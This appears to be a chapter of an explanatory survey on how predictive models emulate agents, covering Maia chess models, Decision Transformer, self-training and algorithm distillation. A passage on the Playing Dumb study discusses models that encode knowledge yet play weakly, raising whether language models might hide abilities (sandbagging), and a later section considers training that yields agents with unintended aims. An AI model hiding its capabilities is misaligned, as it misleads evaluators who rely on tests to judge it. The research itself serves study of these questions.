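Karvonen's models had to infer the players' strength. The Maia models, which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built to predict human moves, receive it as an input. Maia-2, from 2024, sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced, uses a sliding scale instead. It learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and represents a player rated k by the mixture

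e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

A 1500-rated player is thus 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". On the same test positions, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. No predictor could reach 100%, because a player may choose a different move when the same position comes up again.

Monroe and colleagues also found that accuracy improved substantially when the model was given the last seven positions as well as the current one, but going back 31 positions didn't help any further. This history is almost useless for finding the best move, which depends only on the current position and a few details such as castling rights. But people form plans, and their recent moves give clues to what they will do next, so the model was getting information about the player from the history.

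This design is not specific to human players. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, and Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with the resulting network than with an older network of similar size. The model came to resemble whichever agent's moves it had to predict.

The rating input lets researchers study what happens inside a model when it is set to play badly. Suppose Maia-2, set to a rating below 1100, leaves a knight where the opponent can take it. The low rating might have stopped the network from representing the threat, or the network might represent the threat just as well and choose the bad move anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these two explanations. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at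 higher ratings, and never goes back to a worse move as the rating rises. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

They then listed 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern a single square, such as whether the piece on it has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, threats to the king and features such as open files. For each concept, they fitted probes to Maia-2's activations at each of the 11 rating settings. Average accuracy was about 96% at every setting. A probe fitted only at the highest setting was still right about 93% of the time at the lowest. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated prediction dealt with at least one of these concepts that the low-rated prediction failed to deal with, so the concepts were relevant to the mistakes.

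Jiao and colleagues next tested whether this information was enough to choose good moves. They froze the whole network except its output layer, the final step that turns 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each move, and retrained that layer to choose the best move. The layer can only reweigh what the rest of the network has already computed, so any improvement must come from information already present at the low rating. In the lowest band, below 1200, the share of positions in which the model chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In the highest band, which had little room to improve, it rose from 89.4% to 91.2%. To check whether the retrained layer had simply adapted to the low-rated activations, the researchers also trained one on activations from the highest setting only. That layer still reached 80.0% in the lowest band.

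In another test, the researchers amplified the internal features most closely associated with a given concept, without changing the weights. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

Together, these results suggest that Maia-2 still encodes the threats a novice misses when it emulates one. A person who leaves a knight hanging has often just not seen the attack. Maia-2 makes the same move even though its activations contain information about the attack, so it matches the person's behaviour but probably not its cause. Critics of the word "simulator" would expect this, since they argue that predicting something seldom requires re-enacting it. We might also expect it from the training, because one network has to predict players of every strength, and representing threats helps it predict which ones a weak player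 will overlook.

Jiao and colleagues point out that the result also has practical consequences. A simulated pupil that makes realistic mistakes may be a poor guide to what real pupils know, and testing a model in a weak role may underestimate what it can do in another role.

The 14.4% figure is low by design, because the researchers kept only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest. The concepts describe the current board and don't include planning several moves ahead, which may be where novices and experts differ most. The retrained layer's success doesn't show that Maia-2 normally adjusts its strength there, since the rating enters earlier in the network and the original output layer is the same for every rating. Jiao and colleagues say that other mechanisms may also be at work, and that their experiments don't show whether language models adjust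 in the same way or ever hide their abilities deliberately.

Another weakness of the retraining is that it used a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, trained only on positions where the best move dealt with that concept. Training a layer on threats to one particular square in effect supplies the information that this square matters. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original one in every band except the lowest. The low-rated activations therefore contain enough information to find the right move once the relevant concept has been identified. A strong player also has to identify it, and the experiment provides less evidence about that ability.

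### Playing better than anyone in the record

Maia's designers wanted it to reproduce human mistakes. Changing how a model chooses its moves can remove many of these mistakes, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) showed that the resulting player can be stronger than everyone it learned from.

Their theory starts with k players, where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. If each position in the data is equally likely to come from any of them, a perfect predictor learns their average:

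f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).

Sampling moves from this average is like picking one of the players at random for every move. The expected quality of the moves is the average of the players' own, so it can't be higher than the best player's. (The proof depends on the players being equally likely. If the position itself gives a clue to who is playing, a predictor could give more weight to whoever handles such positions well, and might then beat them all.)

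The result changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its predicted probabilities unchanged. Near 0, it almost always plays the single most likely move. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. Averaged across the players, the best move has a probability of 50% and each mistake about 17%. At temperature 1, the model finds the best move half the time, like the players. Near 0, it almost always finds the best move, because the players' mistakes differ and no single mistake is as likely. This amounts to a majority vote. If all three players made the same mistake 60% of the time, a model sampling near 0 would almost always make that mistake too.

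To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games in which no player was rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500 on Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo. The models never saw the ratings. At a temperature close to 0, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature increased the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. That fits the idea that a vote matters most when a weak player would blunder.

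The model trained only on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They found that people's moves in a given position were less varied in the 1500 data. This is modest support for the explanation, because they could measure it only in positions that many games share, mostly openings and some endgames. They also stress that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of its experts.

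At low temperature, a model trained on the games of 1000-rated players does not emulate any of them, because none of them reliably avoids the blunders it avoids. The same trained network can therefore emulate a weak player or act as a committee of weak players, depending on the temperature, which is set independently of training. Models trained on experts' moves, by contrast, often play worse than the experts.

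### From ratings to named players

The differences between players, which a majority vote treats as noise, also make each player recognizable. Earlier versions of Maia needed about 5,000 games to learn an individual's style, and a typical person would take around 1,000 hours to play that many. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 20 games in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They first trained Maia-2 further on players with long records, giving each player their own vector in place of a rating band. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar known player and copies that player's vector. A little training on the new player's games then adjusts the copy. With 20 games, accuracy in predicting new players' moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%.

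Gains on famous players are about as small. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained ten copies of Karvonen's larger model, each on a different grandmaster's games. On held-out games, a copy predicted its own grandmaster's moves about 48% of the time on average, compared with about 47% for copies trained on other grandmasters. Carlson added a style vector for each of thousands of strong players to a model that already used Maia-3 and an engine, which lowered the log loss by a further 0.4%. The vectors improved predictions more for weaker players, perhaps because those players have more reasonable-looking moves to choose between. As Carlson intended, the vectors contained little information about ratings, since the rest of the model already had the rating.

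Once a model has the position and the player's strength, knowing who is playing adds little to the prediction of a single move, but the small advantage adds up over many moves. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. With one of the methods, the correct player's model had an average log loss 0.0044 lower per move than the other players' models. That gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the right player over a game of 40 moves, and more than a hundred billion to one over the roughly 5,900 test positions available for each player. The correct model predicted best for all eight players. In a similar test by Frisoni and colleagues, it predicted best for nine of the ten grandmasters. Its advantage was largest in the opening but persisted into the endgame, so the models had learned more than each player's favourite openings.

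The strongest players are harder to predict for a different reason. Carlson found that Maia-3 predicts their moves less well than it could, and that giving it an engine's evaluation of each plausible move helps. For blitz (fast) games by people rated above 3000, log loss fell by 18.5% and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was tiny for players rated between 2500 and 2800. The engine helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Carlson suggests that very strong players calculate ahead, which a model trained to recognize typical moves can't do well enough.

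Carlson repeated the experiment with Go to test whether top players might instead have memorized engine moves. Engine evaluations helped predict professionals' moves about as much in 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman engines, as in 2025. They didn't help predict amateurs' moves. Calculation is therefore the better explanation, and the game record shows only its results.

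Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good likeness. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, gave Maia-2 a vector for each of 16 twentieth-century champions, which raised its average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a search through possible continuations lowered accuracy to 26.3% but brought the models closer to the champions on the researchers' own measure, which compares the overall mix of board changes a player and a model produce. The researchers reasonably argue that accuracy penalizes natural variation, but a model can produce the right mix of moves while playing them in the wrong positions. They also warn that some of the improvement on their measure may come from the search smoothing the distribution.

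Frisoni and colleagues combined five of their grandmaster copies into one network, adding a small component that chooses which two to use at each step. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the best single copy scored 65.6% and the combination about 69%. The combination also did better than ones whose parts had learned from random portions of the same games. As in *Transcendence*, combining varied sources produced stronger play than any one source.

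Hanna's main question was whether models of individuals can predict what happens when those individuals meet. Hanna removed every game that the eight players had played against each other, 1,609 in all, and learned each player only from games against outsiders. The underlying network had never seen the eight either. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games, and Hanna compared these with the withheld ones using the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

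TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

How closely the models matched the players' results and openings depended on the method. Replacing the rating input with a vector for each player brought the mix of wins, draws and losses closer to the real one, reducing the distance from 0.164 with generic elite models to 0.150, but changed the openings little. Adjusting the scores of the five most likely moves to suit each player reduced the distance for openings from 0.555 to 0.437 but hardly changed the results.

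Of the 40,320 ways to match eight models with eight names, the correct one reproduced the real openings best when the score-adjusting method was used. This is good evidence that the models' play kept individual characteristics even against opponents that were absent from their training.

The size of the effect is less certain. Some pairs had only 25 real games, so even a perfect model would show a large distance by chance. Hanna estimated this chance distance at 0.32 for the personalised models and 0.38 for the generic ones, so small samples could account for about half of the apparent improvement in openings. In every version of the experiment, Stockfish also steered the models away from poor moves, and the models couldn't resign or agree a draw, though grandmasters often do. Hanna couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from imperfect models of the players and how much comes from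 players adapting to a specific opponent, for example by preparing an opening.

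## Does the emulated agent act as well as the recorded one?

A model trained on weak players' chess games can beat those players, but a model trained on experts' games often plays worse than the experts. Imperfect prediction explains part of the shortfall. *RAIL* (2026), a paper about learners that copy better-informed teachers, points out that a learner's errors lead it into situations the teacher never encountered, where it can't recover. But an agent built from a predictor can also do badly when its predictions are as good as the data allow. A larger network or more data of the same kind won't fix this, because the mistake is using the predictions as decisions.

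### Acting on knowledge the record leaves out

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert who trades a stock and knows from private information whether its price is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit. The record contains the trades and profits but not the private information. If rises and falls are equally common, a perfect predictor trained on this record assigns "buy" and "sell" a probability of 0.5 each. After either action, it assigns "profit" a probability of 1, because every recorded trade was profitable.

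All of this is correct as a forecast of the expert. But if the model itself trades, its decision to buy amounts to a coin toss, so it makes a profit only half the time while still predicting a profit with certainty. The model's input looks the same whether the expert or the model chose to buy, but only the expert's choice is evidence that the price will rise. The model treats its own sampled action as evidence of something the recorded agent knew, which researchers call an auto-suggestive delusion.

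Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explained the error with a notation from the study of causes, in which do(a) means that somebody set the action to a from outside, without the knowledge that normally guides it. For the trader,

P(rise | buy) = 1, but P(rise | do(buy)) = ½.

A model that acts should treat its own past actions as interventions, do(a), and only what happens afterwards as evidence. Ordinary training on a record teaches it to treat the actions as evidence too.

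In a single trade, the false confidence does no harm, because a trader without the private information can't do better than chance. Over a series of actions, it can stop the model from learning from its results. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model doesn't know, so it starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best.

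Suppose the model samples arm 3. It updates as if the expert had chosen the arm, which raises arm 3's weight from 0.2 to 0.6. Then the arm pays nothing. That failure should have cut the weight from 0.2 to about 0.08, but the weight ends up at 0.33, higher than before the pull. Each pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6 (0.6/0.1), while each failure multiplies them by 1/3 (0.25/0.75), so arm 3's weight would keep rising even if it never paid out.

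Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls in which arm 1 was the best. The model pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run, pulled arm 2 fourteen times in another, and settled on arm 1 in the third. When the model treated its own pulls as do(a), it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

The delusion is harmless while the model also generates the results of its actions. In a rollout of the trading record, every trade makes money, and the sequence looks like a gifted trader's history. The problem appears only when a real market supplies the next price. In *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*, Li, Jafari and Matta (2026) warn that a plausible generated trajectory doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of actions imposed on it. Their models had to push a ball up a tilted board in a simulator. Besides using 216 successful episodes,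 the researchers reset the simulator to recorded moments and tried other actions, producing 65,195 short records of what happens when an action departs from the demonstration. Returning to a recorded moment is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real market or wolf hunt.

### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues built a small game to measure the delusion. A padlock has 15 two-way switches and opens when they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, but the last five are different in every game. The recorded experts know the whole code and open the padlock in at most 15 moves. A small network trained on their games can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the rest. It also learns that the padlock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches, so it predicts success after its own guesses too.

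The researchers compared the model's predicted probability of success with the true probability using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The model scored 1.386, the same as a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. After they trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, the score fell to 0.177.

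However, the share of padlocks the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who flips each unknown switch at most once can try at most six of the switches' 32 possible settings, which limits its success rate to 19%. The retrained model was still below that limit, which suggests that it had learned how often its guesses fail but had not learned to go back and try others. It did keep what it had learned from the experts, since a model trained only on random play opened just 0.05% of padlocks.

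Ortega and colleagues proposed a different solution, which they call counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done. The model learns how an expert would continue from the model's own choices, so it still emulates the expert. But the method needs an expert who can respond to those choices. A trading firm could perhaps ask its trader to do this, but a biologist couldn't get the same help from a wolf. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert, because if the model's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a game with a different code.

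### Asking for a high score

Most records mix good and bad play, and somebody who builds an agent usually wants the good play. The chess researchers could set a rating. For records without ratings, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used the outcome. They trained a predictor on sequences of the form

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and Rₜ is the return-to-go, meaning the total reward the recorded agent collected from that step to the end. During training, this number comes from the record. Afterwards, the user fills in the return they want, the model predicts an action, and the program subtracts any reward received and repeats. In effect, the model predicts what agents who went on to score this much did in this situation.

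Asking a model for a high return works surprisingly well when outcomes depend little on chance. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks around a network of points. When they asked it for the highest possible return, it produced shortest routes, although the walks in the data were not aimed at any destination. On a set of simulated running and hopping tasks, their model averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while plain behaviour cloning on the same data averaged 46.4. Cloning only the best-scoring part of the data often did about as well as their model, so asking for a high return seems to work largely by picking out the better behaviour in the record.

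The agents with high scores may simply have been lucky, though. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three choices, played at random in the data. One choice always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the episodes that ended with a payment of 1, a third came from this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average is

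−2.5 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ ≈ −0.17,

even though it could have had 1 for certain. More data can't help, because a third is the correct proportion. Paster and colleagues proved that asking for an outcome produces it reliably only if knowing the outcome would reveal nothing about how chance events turned out. That holds for a game without dice or a random opponent, but not for most of what animals and traders do.

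Hidden facts cause a similar problem. Ortega and colleagues note that the user chooses the goal, but the model treats it as evidence about those facts. A model asked for a profit, for example, acts as if the request made the price more likely to rise.

How well the emulated agent acts also depends on the reward threshold used to select the recorded actions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) considers a machine with 100 arms. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to give close to 0 or close to 1. A program picks arms at random, keeps only the pulls whose reward exceeded the threshold, and imitates them. Fairly high thresholds work well because the reliable arm passes them most often. If the threshold is set too high, most of the pulls that pass come from the volatile arms, and the imitator does worse than random picking.

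Paster and colleagues group the recorded trajectories so that a trajectory's group doesn't depend on luck, then ask the model for a high group average. This raised scores from 0.80 to 0.99 in the board game Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048, where 1 is the maximum. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several later methods that also reduce the effect of luck. Chess ratings average over many games, so asking for a 2500-rated player selects for skill much more than luck, but few records of non-human agents include anything like a rating.

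### Expecting a weaker player to take over

Asking a model for a win can also lead it to avoid its best move. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Opening with hearts wins half the time, whatever the player does next. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, but any other sequence that opens with diamonds loses. Diamonds is therefore the best opening for a player who will choose diamonds in the next two rounds as well.

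Suppose the record comes from players who choose at random. Half of them open with hearts and win half the time, which accounts for ¼ of all games. The other half open with diamonds, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, which gives another ⅛. So

P(hearts first | win) = ¼ / (¼ + ⅛) = ⅔.

A model asked for a win opens with hearts two thirds of the time. When it opens with diamonds, it always finishes correctly, because every recorded winner who opened that way did so. The model would win every game if it always opened with diamonds, but it wins only two thirds of them. Its prediction of the opening reflects how random players would continue after it, although the model itself won't continue that way.

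Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses actions as if a different, usually weaker, agent would make its later choices. They measure it by how much asking for a win changes the model's behaviour:

κ(π) = Σₛ D_KL( π(a | s, win) ‖ π(a | s) ).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, π(a | s, win) is the same probability among rollouts that end in a win, and D_KL is the KL divergence. The measure is zero when the model's action probabilities are the same in winning rollouts as in all rollouts.

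The effect depends on how strong the recorded players were. If they were all strong, a promising opening would usually have led to a good result, so we would not expect the model to avoid it. If most were weak, we would expect a model asked for wins to avoid sound but difficult plans, such as a chess sacrifice that works only if followed by five accurate moves.

### What happens when a model trains on its own play

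Letting the model play, training it on the games it wins, and repeating the process fixes the incoherence. In the card game, the model now finishes correctly whenever it opens with diamonds, so diamonds win more often in its own games than they did in the random ones. When the model was first asked for a win, it opened with diamonds with probability ⅓. Each further round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with diamonds, so the probability rises to ½, ⅔, ⅘, 8/9 and so on.

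Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The game has a finite number of situations, actions and steps, and its only reward is a win or a loss at the end. The starting policy also has to give every action some probability in every situation. The proof works backwards from the last move. After k rounds, the probability of a last move is

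πₖ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · P(win | s, a)ᵏ,

where π₀ is the starting policy. The moves with the best chance of winning gradually crowd out the rest. Once the last move is settled, the move before it gets judged by a correct continuation, and so on back to the opening. As the policy converges, the incoherence falls to zero.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, extended this to games with rewards along the way and no fixed length. Miroslav Štrupl and colleagues had proved a closely related result in 2022 for a method that makes the same updates. The process can only find the best policy that uses actions the starting policy sometimes took, and it can be very slow. In Russo's example of two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises a random player's success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement.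 Russo also proved that a round can't make the policy worse as long as "success" means what the user wants. All of these proofs assume that the model learns the exact probabilities, which a real network trained on a limited number of games does not.

Douglas and colleagues tested their theorem on noughts and crosses. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on its own games. The table shows its average score, counting a draw as half a win.

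| | Moving first, win requested | Moving second, win requested | Moving first, nothing requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The model improved even when moving second, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining. But 0.83 is still poor, since a careful person would beat a random opponent nearly every time. The measured difference between the model's behaviour with and without the request fell and then rose again. The experiment therefore supports the claim about performance better than the claim about incoherence, though the rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit.

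*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) tested whether retraining adds anything that more sampling wouldn't, using a robot policy that takes the desired quality of movement as an input. The researchers compared two ways of using 1,800 attempts. In one condition, all the attempts came from the original policy, set to the highest quality. In the other, they collected 300 attempts at a time, graded them and retrained the policy on the results before collecting more. None of the successful attempts by the original policy was as smooth as the median attempt by the final retrained policy.

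Language models have a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They also rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Errors in the input are evidence of a careless author. Similarly, Karvonen's chess model played like a weak player after random opening moves.

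Versions of the Qwen3 models that were trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards succeeding at the task. They also note that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the input, which might have made each turn more independent. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

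### From emulation to optimization

Training a model on its own play removes both the delusion and the incoherence, but for different reasons. The delusion goes away because the training data now show the real results of the model's own actions, failures included. In these games, the model's guesses at the padlock are unrelated to the hidden code, so the data no longer suggest a connection. This happens even if nobody selects the successful games. The incoherence goes away because, in each round of training, somebody selects those games or asks the model for success.

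Either way, the model becomes less of an emulator. After the padlock retraining, it predicted its own games instead of an expert's. The noughts-and-crosses model began to play better even without a request for a win, so its ordinary behaviour had moved away from the games it first learned from. The proof of the convergence theorem shows that the final policy drops every action that isn't optimal and keeps the record's proportions only among equally good actions. Apart from these ties, any two groups of recorded agents would lead to the same policy, whatever their goals, as long as each group tried every action.

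Russo makes the connection to reinforcement learning exact. Let ρ be a model's success rate and ℓ its average log loss on its own successful rollouts. If the model collects new rollouts after every small adjustment, then

−∇ℓ = (1/ρ) ∇ρ,

where ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the model's internal numbers change. Getting better at predicting one's own successes is therefore the same as becoming more successful, up to the size of the step. Russo shows that this procedure is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

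janus's argument that training gives a predictor no reason to steer the world assumed that its rollouts never affect its training. That assumption fails here. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* raises a milder form of the same issue by imagining a GPT model whose training data contain more and more text that GPT itself wrote. Such a model might start to recognize its own output, even if nobody is selecting for success. With selection, there is a direct pressure towards whatever outcome the selector counts as success, and this is the stage at which training could plausibly produce an agent with aims that no recorded agent had.

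### Which records leave out the most

*RAIL* gives a simple condition under which a learner loses nothing by copying a better-informed agent. The agent's private observations must not help predict its next action once we know what the learner can see. Games between chess engines nearly meet this condition. An engine calculates its move from the position, which is in the record, so a strong enough model could in principle do the same, though the calculation may be too long for a given model.

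An emulated agent can perform worse when it lacks information the recorded agent had, and further training doesn't make up for this. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied a language model that learns from a version of itself that has been given a reference solution. Starting from partial answers on which the model had failed, the informed version reached the correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the model itself. An unrelated reference gave no advantage. The learner can at best match the informed version's average behaviour over all the solutions it might have been given. Li and colleagues found an even larger effect when they gave their ball-pushing models the wrong tilt for the board. The best model's success rate fell from 90% to 10%.

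Hidden information does less harm if the learner can recover it. A critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), uses recoverability as the test of whether a teacher's extra information is safe to learn from. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that a learner can sometimes use the history of an expert's behaviour to infer what the expert could see. An animal's hunger might be recoverable in this way, since a hungry animal may move differently for hours, but a scent that reaches it at one moment leaves no trace in its earlier track.

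By this standard, a record of positions from an animal's collar omits most of what the animal knew, including smells, sounds, memories and the whereabouts of other animals. If a model trained on such records controlled a robot, it could sample a sharp turn at random and then continue as if there were prey ahead. Market orders leave out the traders' research, holdings and orders elsewhere, so the stock trader in Douglas and colleagues' example is only slightly simplified. Records of an opponent's manoeuvres may omit even more, because the opponent has a reason to hide its plans.

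The output of another AI system can be just as incomplete if it comes without the instructions and reasoning that led to it. But a developer can often save those too, while it is rarely possible to record what a wolf smelled or a trader suspected.

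## What is passed on when the data were made by other AI systems?

AI systems are probably the easiest agents to record. A developer who trains a game-playing program can save every screen it received, every button it pressed and every point it scored, from its first random moves to its best play. If something is missing from the log, the developer can usually run the program again. So if predictive models can learn to emulate agents from anything other than human writing, they should be able to do it from these records.

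A predictor trained on the play of fully trained programs can learn their policies. If the data cover the programs' complete training histories, including early failures, it may also learn something about how they improved. Language models can even pick up a trait from another model's output, such as a preference for owls, when that output seems unrelated to owls. This effect isn't emulation in the sense used so far.

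### Learning from finished players

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, introduced Gato, a DeepMind model that learned hundreds of policies at once. Of its 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks such as Atari games, simulated robots and puzzles, and these made up 85.3% of the data sampled in training. The control data came mainly from specialist programs, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own task. Gato learned from them by behaviour cloning on a very large scale. The researchers turned screens, joint angles, button presses and ordinary text into one long string of tokens, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter network to predict the tokens that were text or actions.

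Two tasks can look identical on the screen, so the researchers began each control task in the tests by giving Gato part of a successful demonstration to indicate which task it was. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It reached at least the average human score in 23 Atari games, though the specialists still played those games better.

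The specialists' logs covered their training, but Reed and colleagues found it worked best to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist eventually achieved. This removed most of the poor play, and with it most of the evidence of how the specialists improved. Gato's input was also only 1,024 tokens long, often less than a single episode. Gato therefore learned to imitate skilled play but had little chance to learn how an agent becomes skilled. According to *REGENT* (2024), it struggled with an Atari game that was missing from its training data even after further training on that game.

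A current successor does better on new tasks, partly because it was trained on a different kind of data. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) collected more than 700 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including controlling robot hands, driving and heating buildings. They recorded expert programs whose actions had varying amounts of random noise added. The model receives a shuffled set of these steps, each with a situation, an action and a reward, and then a new situation from the same task. It has to predict what the expert would do there without the noise.

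That resembles the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed. It is practical here because the experts are programs, and a researcher can run the same query on a program a million times.

Polubarov and colleagues held back 46 tasks for testing. When they gave the model 2,500 steps of expert play on a new task, it averaged more than 75% of the expert's score in four of the ten domains. With no demonstration and only its own experience to rely on, it did about as well in eight domains but worse on new tasks for robot arms and for pairs of robot hands. The model can't move to an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks has its own input and output format. So policies pass from one AI system to another, and they carry over to new tasks that resemble the old ones.

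### Learning from a learner

Reinforcement learning usually takes thousands of episodes, and the program improves because training changes its weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues asked whether a predictor could learn how to improve from a record of this training (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022).

Their method starts by training a separate program from scratch on each of many tasks and saving everything that happens. Each history is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards:

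o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, o_T, a_T, r_T.

They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from what came before. If hₜ₋₁ is the history up to the previous step, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

added up over all steps and all histories. This is the ordinary log loss. What differs from Gato is that the histories include the whole of training, and the model's input stretches over several episodes. Finally, the researchers freeze the weights and put the model into a new task with an empty input, which fills up with the model's own experience as it plays.

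One of the test tasks, Dark Room, shows why the model might improve. A program moves around a 9 × 9 grid, receives only its own coordinates as input, and gets a reward when it stands on a hidden goal. It wanders early in training, then gradually learns to go straight to the goal. If the transformer's input holds episodes 40 to 43 of such a training history, it has to predict play that is slightly better than any in that input to predict episode 44 well. When the transformer plays for itself, each slightly better episode becomes part of the input for the next.

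The method worked in every environment Laskin and colleagues tried. One version of Dark Room, where the program must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, has 6,561 possible tasks. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but the model played almost perfectly on tasks that were mostly new to it. In a three-dimensional water maze, where the model saw only images from its own viewpoint, it came within 13% of a model trained to learn quickly through direct practice. Transformers trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore or improve. Given some mediocre play to start from, they kept playing at about that level, while the model trained on whole histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

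The most telling test used a gambling machine with ten arms. In the training histories, rewards were more likely on the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. For the test, the researchers switched this to the even-numbered arms. The model trained on these histories still did nearly as well as the algorithm that had produced them, which balances trying unfamiliar arms against using the best one found so far. A model that had only picked up a habit of choosing odd-numbered arms would have done badly, so the result is evidence that this model had learned a way of learning which arms are best.

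The transformer can also learn faster than the program it copies, partly because the original programs ran many instances in parallel, and each instance's record shows quick progress that came partly from the others. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain with a single instance by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, so that the transformer saw larger improvements from one episode to the next. The original programs still ended up playing slightly better than the transformer. Because it learns faster, the transformer doesn't strictly emulate the recorded learner, much as the chess model at low temperature doesn't strictly emulate any of the weak players it learned from.

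### Why the learner's record is safer to copy

Laskin and colleagues found that the model needed input spanning about two to four episodes to become a nearly optimal learner. The reason is similar to the problem with the stock trader, whose private information was missing from the record.

An expert in Dark Room knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The record of a single episode doesn't contain that knowledge, so a transformer trained on expert play is susceptible to the auto-suggestive delusion. A program at the start of training knows nothing about the goal, and everything it learns later comes from rewards in its history. If the transformer can see the whole history, the recorded agent has no relevant information that the transformer lacks, so the delusion doesn't arise.

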